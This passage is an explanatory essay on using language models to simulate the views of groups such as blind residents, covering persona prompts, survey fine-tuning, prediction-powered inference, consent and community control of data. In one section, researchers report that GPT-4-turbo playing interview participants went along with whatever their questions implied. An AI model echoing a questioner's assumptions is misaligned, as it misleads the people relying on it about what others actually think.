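In Wang and colleagues' tests, prompting a model with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants than using a label such as "Black man" did. People sign their writing with a name far more often than with a racial label, so a name may lead a model towards text by members of a group instead of text about them. The tests used two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Answers prompted with names still differed from participants' answers, and names did not always improve on labels, as with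 Black men in Llama-2. They helped less with White men and women.

This remedy is unavailable for many groups. A name doesn't show that someone is blind or non-binary, and the models misportrayed both groups on most measures.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested prompts that gave the persona a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", on five newer open models. It also tested an interview format, in which the persona's identity appears as the answer to an interviewer's question. Both changes reduced the number of words that set a group's self-descriptions apart, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Both also nearly stopped the models from answering English prompts in other languages when they played Hispanic people.

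Less stereotyped self-descriptions are not necessarily more accurate, and *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared the models' survey answers with real ones but not their self-descriptions. The best model's average distance from real opinions was 0.14 with a label in an ordinary prompt and 0.12 with the same label in the interview format, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Names may therefore reduce stereotypes partly by giving the model a weaker hint about who is speaking. Models also sometimes mistook surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones, and one described a Mr Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

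### Higher temperature

A user can get more varied answers by raising a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that after "Blind passengers need", a model gives "help" a probability of 90 per cent and "information" 9.9 per cent, while 10,000 nonsensical words share the remaining 0.1 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the probability of "information" to about 16 per cent, which is the kind of change the user wanted. But it also increases the combined probability of the nonsensical words to about 8 per cent.

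Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. It used as many unusual words as people did only at 1.4, when its answers stopped making sense, and even then it was less varied than people on the three other measures.

### Personas without demographic labels

Some users want varied reactions and don't need to know what any particular group thinks. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues compared demographic personas with ones based on personality types, star signs, political leanings or random details, such as having a cat named George. They asked the personas about three topics, including an imaginary app for renting other people's personalities, and measured how much each kind of persona's answers varied.

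All four models could reach their widest range of answers without demographic labels. Prompts with random details usually worked best, though their scores on one measure were inflated because the answers often repeated details from the persona. These prompts also avoid essentialising, since they don't suggest that a person's race explains her opinion of an app. With demographic labels, GPT-4 opened replies as a Black woman with phrases like "Hey girl!" and replies as a White man with "Hey buddy".

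The team did not compare these answers with human ones, so the result supports using such personas for brainstorming but not for learning what people think. A company looking for flaws in an app could use the cat owner persona, but the council officer could not, because she needs to know about blind people in particular.

More elaborate prompting hasn't helped much with newer models either. Bang and colleagues found that simulating a panel of sixteen personas was not consistently better than asking a model directly for percentages. No prompt that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried made a model combine two identities.

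### Real survey results in the prompt

A council may have survey results for all its residents but none for a small group among them. Bang and colleagues found that giving a model the result for a whole population can greatly improve its estimate for a group within it. Adding the overall result to the prompt made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on American polls as accurate as a random sample of 163 group members, up from 27.

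Most of this gain comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts that 50 per cent of all residents and 60 per cent of blind residents want an extra bus stop, but a survey shows that only 40 per cent of all residents do. The model's estimate for all residents was 10 points too high, so its estimate for blind residents was probably too high as well, and subtracting 10 points lowers that estimate to 50 per cent. This subtraction alone made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates as accurate as those from a sample of 116.

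The subtraction removes the error that the two predictions share, but leaves any error in the predicted difference between blind residents and everyone else. The officer wants to know that difference, and a model that learned from sighted writers is likely to get it wrong. Pollsters also regularly ask about the groups in the polls, such as women, young voters and party supporters.

Real poll results help more than additional models do. For estimates of the whole population, combining Claude Fable 5.2 with twelve other models helped only as much as 1.5 extra respondents, while showing it the results of three other questions from the same poll helped as much as 7 extra respondents.

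### Simulations based on interviews

A prompt can also contain a person's own account of her life. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions from this material, with the answers to those questions removed.

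| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph by the participant about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details were barely more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Interviews added about 9 percentage points, and most of that gain remained when the team deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript.

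The richer material also reduced flattening. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 per cent of the real one with demographic details alone, and 87 per cent with interviews and surveys. In a test on 200 participants, simulations based on demographics agreed with the person they represented 61 per cent of the time, and with a simulation that had no information about the person 75 per cent of the time. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent, so the simulations were now closer to the person than to the uninformed simulation.

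The gaps narrowed between some groups but not others. The next table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the group the model predicted best and the one it predicted worst.

| Groups defined by | Demographic details | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 |

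Using interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. The smaller gap for education may also be less reliable than it looks, because only 2.3 per cent of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 per cent. None of these comparisons covers disability. Several of the researchers have since founded or hold equity in companies that build simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data earlier.

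In games where participants divided or risked real money, however, predictions based on interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those based on demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake.

This remedy also requires finding the people first. If the officer had interviewed forty blind residents at such length, some of them would probably have told her about the road by the clinic. If they had agreed to that use of their interviews, a model could then suggest how they might answer a question she forgot to ask, but she could also telephone them and ask it herself.

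### Training on a group's answers

Developers can also fine-tune a model, changing its parameters by training it further on survey answers. Survey data record which group gave each answer, information that web text usually lacks. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups. They trained the models to match each group's full distribution of answers, so the training did not favour the majority's answer.

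The team then tested the models on questions that were not in the training data. For Llama-3-70B, the largest model, the average Wasserstein distance from real answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094, and the other three models improved slightly more. Treating every option as equally likely would have given a distance of 0.178, and sampling error alone would have produced about 0.031.

Fine-tuning also corrected much of the error in a model that had been through preference training. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 before fine-tuning, far worse than treating all options as equally likely, because it put most of its probability on a single option. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.109, almost as good as the version without preference training.

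The table gives Llama-3-70B's distances for five of the groups. The last column shows the improvement divided by the part of the original distance that sampling error can't explain.

| Group | Sampling error alone | Before training | After training | Avoidable distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.012 | 0.131 | 0.084 | 39% |
| Black | 0.031 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 36% |
| Hispanic | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 43% |
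| Muslim | 0.089 | 0.171 | 0.144 | 33% |
| Hindu | 0.079 | 0.181 | 0.157 | 24% |

Training made the model more accurate for all five groups, but the gap between White people and the two religious minorities did not narrow. The distance for Muslims was 0.040 greater than for White people before training and 0.060 greater afterwards. This comparison probably understates the model's accuracy for Muslims, because few Muslims took part in the surveys and much of the distance measured for them is sampling error. With sampling error subtracted, the model was at least as accurate for Muslims as for White people. Hindus gained the least with or without this correction.

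The training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. In Llama-2-7B, it removed more than half of the avoidable distance for people aged 18 to 29, but only slightly more than a quarter for people whose race the survey recorded as "other". That category combines people of many backgrounds, which may explain the smaller gain.

*AlignSurvey* (2025) reports a clearer narrowing of gaps between groups. Its fine-tuned models treated groups more equally than general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did, with notable gains for people aged 76 or over, rural residents and people with incomes below ¥50,000.

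Models can also be trained on what a group's members write online, but the results are weaker. Suh and colleagues tested an earlier system that combines several models, each trained on text from a different community. It identified a group's most common answer more often than simple prompting did. But its predicted spread of answers was at a distance of 0.285 from the group's actual spread, which is worse than treating all options as equally likely. Online communities also overrepresent some members of a group and miss others.

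### Using a small sample to correct many predictions

Statisticians can correct a model's estimate without changing the model. In prediction-powered inference, they collect a small number of real answers, measure the model's average error in predicting them, and subtract that error from an estimate based on many more predictions.

Suppose a national charity keeps a register of blind people that records their age, region and degree of sight. It wants to know how many support a plan to remove some bus stops and run more frequent buses. A model predicts answers for 10,000 people on the register, and 70 per cent of the predictions are yes. The charity then telephones another 200 people, chosen at random from the same register. The model predicted that 68 per cent of them would say yes, but only 50 per cent do. The corrected estimate is

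70% + (50% − 68%) = 52%

The model can be badly biased without biasing this result, because its bias raises the 70 and the 68 per cent by the same amount on average and so cancels out.

The charity could also have ignored the model and used the 50 per cent from its telephone calls. Adding the model is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the 200 real answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the standard error of their average is

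0.5 ÷ √200 = 0.035

For the corrected estimate, the standard deviation that matters is that of the model's errors about individuals. Suppose the model wrongly predicted yes for 57 of the 200 people and no for 21. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives a standard error of

0.6 ÷ √200 = 0.042

The 10,000 predictions add almost nothing to this figure, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 200 answers alone. It is about as precise as an estimate from 140 telephone calls. In this example, the correction would improve on the real answers only if the model were wrong about fewer than roughly 56 of the 200 people.

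A refinement avoids this loss by multiplying every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the standard error as small as possible. The worse the model is at telling people apart, the closer λ gets to 0, where the predictions have no effect. In this example the best value is about 0.25, and the estimate becomes

0.25 × 70% + (50% − 0.25 × 68%) = 50.5%

Its standard error is 0.034, so the model has saved the charity about a dozen telephone calls.

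### How much the correction gains

Tests on real surveys have found gains of about this size. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had four models simulate Americans' answers about what they ate, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error was between 35 and 86 per cent of the true value, depending on how the team prompted or trained the models. The team then corrected the estimates with 100 real answers. With λ fixed at 1, the error fell to between 7 and 19 per cent, but the results were only as precise as 57 to 68 real answers alone. With the best λ, the error was 3 to 5 per cent and the results were as precise as 101 to 107 real answers, so nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from having asked 100 people.

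When the number of real answers is fixed, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for correction instead of fine-tuning. If a developer uses every answer for training, none are left to measure the trained model's error.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people for the predictions. They give a simple rule for the gain. If the predictions account for a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a sample of n people becomes about as precise as one of

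n ÷ (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.1, which would be poor for predicting individuals, makes a survey of 1,000 people worth about 1,111.

The best language models Wei and Zhu tested increased the effective size of the surveys by less than 3 per cent on average, though the models were fairly small and stronger ones might add more. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys increased it by 7.5 to 12 per cent. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 people's answers.

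### Small groups

A correction that is right for a whole group can be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose 40 of the charity's 200 respondents have guide dogs. The model predicted that 70 per cent of them would support the plan, and 80 per cent do. It predicted 67.5 per cent support among the other 160, but only 42.5 per cent support it. The overall figures are still 68 per cent predicted and 50 per cent actual, so the overall correction is still to subtract 18 points. Subtracting 18 points from the prediction for guide-dog users would put their support at 52 per cent, when it is really about 80. They need a separate correction, which would have to be estimated from only 40 answers.

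Wei and Zhu warn that corrections based on very small samples can be unstable. In their tests, the gains were also generally smaller for differences between groups than for averages. An official can therefore expect less help from the model in estimating how blind residents' views differ from other people's than in estimating the average view across the town.

Like an audit, the method can't correct for people the survey never reached. It also needs a large file describing people from the same population as the sample. A town is unlikely to have one for its blind residents, and for some groups, such as undocumented immigrants, compiling one could endanger people.

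### The answers themselves

Krsteski and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantee covers only the corrected estimate, not the model's individual answers. After the charity changes its figure from 70 to 52 per cent, 7,000 of the 10,000 simulated answers are still yes. If the model also wrote a reason for each answer, correcting the percentage doesn't change those reasons, which may still describe blind people as sighted writers do. A charity that printed one of them beside the corrected figure would be illustrating a sound statistic with a made-up quotation.

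## Speaking with a group, and when a model should decline

Suppose a model could perfectly predict how every blind resident of the town, including the eight who count stops, would answer any question. The officer could then use it to learn everything she would have learned from forty interviews. She still wouldn't have spoken to any of the residents, and a council may need more from them than information.

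### What a perfect simulation would lack

A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. The patient's agreement permits the surgeon to operate, and the patient can withdraw it at any time before the operation begins. A correct prediction doesn't provide that permission or give the patient that control. A council can move a bus stop without the consent of everyone who uses it, but it needs residents' consent before it announces that they have agreed to the plan, and a person's consent before it builds a simulation of her from her interview.

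Residents can also bargain with the council. The eight who count stops might accept the new stop at the clinic in return for reliable announcements. A perfect simulation could predict that they would take this deal, but the council would have promised them nothing, so they couldn't hold it to the deal if the announcements broke down a year later. Real residents can also refuse to cooperate, talk to a newspaper or vote against the councillors, which gives the council a reason to take their terms seriously.

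Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, made a similar argument about research and product development. They reviewed 16 papers and commercial products that proposed or tested models as substitutes for human participants. The reasons mentioned included speed or scale (14), cost (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting people from harm (6). Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome some of the obstacles, such as invented facts and poor coverage of minority opinions, but argue that substitution would still take power away from participants, who can withhold data, leave, complain or resist. Simulated participants also will not report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist, as a person can.

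They draw on Sherry Arnstein, who argued in her work on public planning that real participation must redistribute power to people excluded from political and economic processes. They also cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who defines representing people as acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to them". On Pitkin's definition, even a perfect simulation would represent residents poorly unless they could correct it, and it would become inaccurate as soon as they changed their minds.

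The argument applies more strongly to some kinds of participation than to others. Someone who answers a telephone poll can hang up, but she doesn't choose the questions and rarely hears what happened to her answers, so she has little power to lose. Replacing a poll with a model therefore takes less power from people than replacing a committee on which they could block a decision. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often use the word "participation" for arrangements that give people as little power as a poll does.

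### People who cannot or do not want to take part

Some people can't take part in decisions that affect them. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to answer a council officer's questions, and interviewers may be unable to reach refugees during a war. Requiring their consent to a simulation would leave them out altogether, and the simulation takes no power from them that they could have used. But they still need someone others can hold to account. A relative who speaks for the resident can notice that she has stopped going out, argue with the council and answer for a mistake. A model could help the relative prepare, but it couldn't take over those duties.

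Other people could take part but would rather not. Agnew and colleagues reply that developers should ask people whether they want to give up their role, instead of deciding for them. This works well for residents tired of consultations, since one might say "ask my sister" and another "use what I told you last year". It also answers much of the argument about protecting people from distress, because a person who knows the risks can judge whether an interview is worth it.

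However, a person who declines an interview hasn't given researchers permission to simulate one. In *Simulacrum of Stories* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), a researcher who studies gig workers described a man who was reluctant to discuss one subject, though she could tell he knew more. A model playing a gig worker might well have answered. If its answer drew on what other workers had told each other in an online forum, it could also have exposed something they never meant researchers to examine.

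### Researchers who interviewed a model

The gig work researcher was one of 19 people whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed in the spring of 2024. All had experience of qualitative research, which studies people's accounts of their lives in depth. Each brought a transcript from a recent project and tried to recreate the interview with GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models. They wrote descriptions of the participants for the model to play and asked it 4 to 20 questions.

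Many of the researchers were surprised by how closely the model's answers resembled what their participants had told them. One had studied homes for older people, and the model reproduced his participants' complaint that they had no say over their daily routines. Another also found a close match, but it made her doubt her own study. She had recruited participants through social media, so both her study and the model had probably missed people who are seldom online.

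The differences became clearer as the conversations went on. Ride-sharing drivers had contradicted one researcher's assumption that the apps gave them too little information, but the model went along with whatever her questions implied. Another researcher said participants are "not supposed to be a yes man". A third, who studies algorithmic management, noticed that the model's "worker" praised the technology for benefits that companies promote to managers but workers don't necessarily experience.

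Newer models may be less agreeable and better at keeping a worker's view apart from a manager's. Most of the 19 were also academics whose work depends on interviewing people, and some may have made up their minds beforehand. But their objections about consent and agency don't depend on the model's quality. Several described participants who had something to say and wanted to influence the result. One researcher said that trans people like themselves want someone to hear them and don't need a computer to tell them that trans lives matter.

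The researchers could imagine some uses for a simulated participant but agreed on none of them. Trainees might practise asking follow-up questions, but could pick up bad habits from an interviewee whose trust they never have to earn. A team might try out its questions before meeting real participants, but could fixate on subjects that only the model had raised.

### Keeping people in the study

Later work has answered the case against substitution in different ways. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tests only whether researchers would reach the same conclusions with models as with people. In an experiment on how accurate political headlines seem, some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. By this standard, there would be no objection to using a model that always led researchers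 to the same conclusions. The standard seems reasonable for judging headlines, because the results don't commit the participants to anything.

Other proposals keep human participants and give models a supporting role. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) recommends methods such as prediction-powered inference, which base estimates on people's answers and use a model's answers only to make those estimates more precise. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulations to test a study's design before people take part. In both cases people remain the source of the evidence, but they don't necessarily gain any say over the questions or what happens to the results. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* goes further, asking anyone choosing such a tool to consider whether it leaves participants more or less able to make decisions about the technology.

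### Control over data and descriptions

Blind residents would have more power over the council's chatbot if they controlled the material it used. First Nations in Canada have set out principles for controlling data about their communities, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Similarly, the local association for the blind might keep the recordings of the forty interviews and allow the council's chatbot to search them for a year. Any resident could withdraw her interview, and the association could end the arrangement if the council misused the recordings.

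If the chatbot searches the recordings for each question, as the system behind Amina searched its collection, a resident can withdraw her interview and later searches won't find it. But if developers have trained the model on her interview, deleting the recording doesn't undo the changes to the model's parameters, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it. A group that wants a real right to withdraw should therefore let the chatbot search its recordings but not let developers train a model on them.

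Members can also write the description of their group that a model uses, or have a veto over it. A veto gives them more power than an invitation to comment, because the council can't note their objection and carry on. But members could also use it to suppress a true but unwelcome finding, such as that few blind people use a service the association campaigned for. The veto should therefore cover anything the council presents as the residents' own view, but not every fact about them.

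### A chatbot designed with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan

A chatbot can also help people speak for themselves. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed one with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, where online hostility continues even though same-sex marriage was legalised in 2019. The team first interviewed ten people about their experiences on social media. One, who is asexual, compared arguing with hostile commenters to giving free lessons to people who don't care.

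Eight people, two of whom had also given interviews, then took part in design workshops. They wanted to describe themselves in their own words instead of choosing from fixed categories, and to see and edit what the system recorded about them. The team built a chatbot called Queerbot on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eleven new people tried it in groups of two or three.

Queerbot shows each user a list of statements headed "What we know about you". Every statement starts with a confidence score of 2, which rises or falls with later conversations, and the system removes the statement if the score reaches 0. Testers deleted mistakes from their lists and added information. To answer questions, the chatbot searches books, films, community websites and personal writing that participants contributed, as well as works of gender theory. When a user brings it a hostile post, it drafts replies in several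 tones and lets the user choose. One tester liked having sharper options because a reply "doesn't have to be friendly to be educational".

Chen and colleagues conclude that participants imagined AI as "a collaborator, rather than a proxy", but some participants also imagined a digital twin that would answer questions about their identity for them. One wanted the twin to continue after their death as a "digital gravestone". A person who commissions her own twin has consented to it and can correct it while she is alive. The participants' wishes therefore support giving people control over their own proxies more than they support banning proxies.

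Testers said Queerbot helped them think about their identities and feel less alone, although one found its comfort "a little hollow compared to real people". These are reactions to a single session of about 100 minutes, from people aged 19 to 31, most of them students. The study did not compare Queerbot with an ordinary chatbot, which might have helped them nearly as much.

### Who does the work, and who decides

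Queerbot could spare its users some explaining, but somebody has to contribute the material, check it and keep hostile people from adding to it. Each tester received about ten US dollars for a session. If a permanent version relied on volunteers, members would still be explaining things without pay, but to a model instead of other people.

Asking members to check simulated interviews can be an even worse use of their time. Kapania and colleagues warn that the work takes effort and can be distressing when a simulation trivialises a reader's own experience. Reading 100 synthetic interviews at ten minutes each would take a blind residents' association almost 17 hours. The officer could hold 40 real interviews of 25 minutes each in that time. If she still wants the synthetic ones checked, she should pay for the work and accept that the association may prefer to spend its time on other things.

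Members who agree to help will have to settle disagreements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any collection favours some experiences over others, and that making common identities easier to understand could leave rarer ones less visible. If the town's blind residents voted on a shared description, the eight who count stops would be outvoted every time. The council could also choose to recognise only an association that already liked the plan, which is the danger Townsend and Lupin saw in letting audiences choose representatives. Partnership on AI uses the term "participant-washing" for a related abuse of large survey platforms, in which organisers frame the questions so that the answers appear to show broad support.

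No procedure will satisfy everyone, but the decisions can be divided between individuals and the group. Each resident could decide what happens to her own interview. The association could decide on the shared description, provided that members who disagree can attach a statement that the majority cannot edit. The stop counters would still be outvoted, but councillors would read their objection as they wrote it.

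### What a model can do when someone asks

A model is right to refuse to speak for a group when the user wants to pass off invented words as the group's testimony or consent, for instance by asking for twenty letters from blind residents in support of the plan. Refusing every question about a group would be a retreat in Alcoff's sense. The officer would still have to write her report, with only her own assumptions to go on, and a blind person who asked how others manage a bus journey would get no help.

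The model can answer in character, which is harmless when everyone treats the result as fiction or practice. A novelist may want to hear how a scene sounds, and the officer may want to find out whether her questions are confusing. The answer becomes dangerous when someone copies it into a report without saying that a model wrote it. A label inside the text, such as "invented example", is more likely to be copied along with the answer than a warning at the start of the conversation.

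If the user wants to know what a group thinks, the model should usually summarise what members and their organisations have said. The summary should identify who made each claim, when and where, and include disagreements among members. It should also separate members' statements from those of charities, officials and researchers who write about them. The user has to check the sources, since a model can invent them or misreport their contents, even when it can search a collection of documents. If the model has no sources, it can offer general knowledge as a list of points to check, without attributing them to anybody.

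The model can also ask what the answer is for, because a list that is good enough for planning an interview may be too weak for deciding where to put a stop. One such question is useful, but a series of them would put off an official with ten days left. The model can also point the user to members' organisations, and it should suggest ways to reach people who belong to none.

### What developers' rules say

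OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the October 2026 version's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

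*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage close to Alcoff's concern. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. By the same reasoning, the council's chatbot should not treat a prediction that blind residents would accept the bus plan as their acceptance.

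That application extends the guidance, which is mainly about the people who give the model instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. The officer is a user, but the residents she asks about have no place in this chain of command. The values of harm minimisation and care protect them, since Newsroom America explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These values can conflict with faithfulness to the officer, who wants a finished list by a deadline.

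Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The officer's request is a difficult case because nothing about it is malicious and a fluent list would please her. Such documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave.

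### A weak answer and a better one

In the bus-service case, the officer asks what blind residents need and mentions that her report is due in ten days. Here is an invented example of a weak answer:

> As an AI, I can't speak for blind people, and their needs vary. But blind passengers need spoken stop announcements, tactile paving at the kerb, braille and large-print timetables, and driver training.

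The opening sounds modest, but the list is exactly what it would have been without it. It has the fault that Alcoff found in speakers who apologise for their background and then give the same talk. The officer would probably delete the first sentence and paste the rest under her heading. In a better answer, each limit would change what she does next:

> I have no information from blind people in your town, so I'd ask you not to report this as their view. Spoken announcements, clear route numbers and driver training are common recommendations for accessible buses, and you could ask residents how much each would help. I can't tell you where the stops should go, because that depends on particular streets and journeys, and residents may want opposite things. Ten days is long enough to telephone some of them. You could contact the local association for the blind, and ask the eye clinic to pass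 on an invitation, because many people with failing sight belong to no association. I suggest starting with an open question, such as which bus journeys they have given up, before you mention any of these features. Could the council approve the vehicles now and leave the stops until you have spoken to people?

This answer doesn't mention the busy road by the clinic either, but the officer learns from it that her list is missing that kind of information, which her first few telephone calls would probably supply. It also identifies the part of the decision where a guess would be riskiest. If she reaches nobody in time, she can say so in her report and recommend that the stops remain provisional.

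The officer may still ask the model to invent a short quotation from a blind resident to make the report more vivid. Councillors would take the quotation as testimony, so the model should decline and offer to draft an invitation to residents instead. A blind resident might ask the same model to help her write to the council about the clinic stop. It should write in the first person if she wants, because she can change every word before she signs the letter and can argue for it at the meeting.
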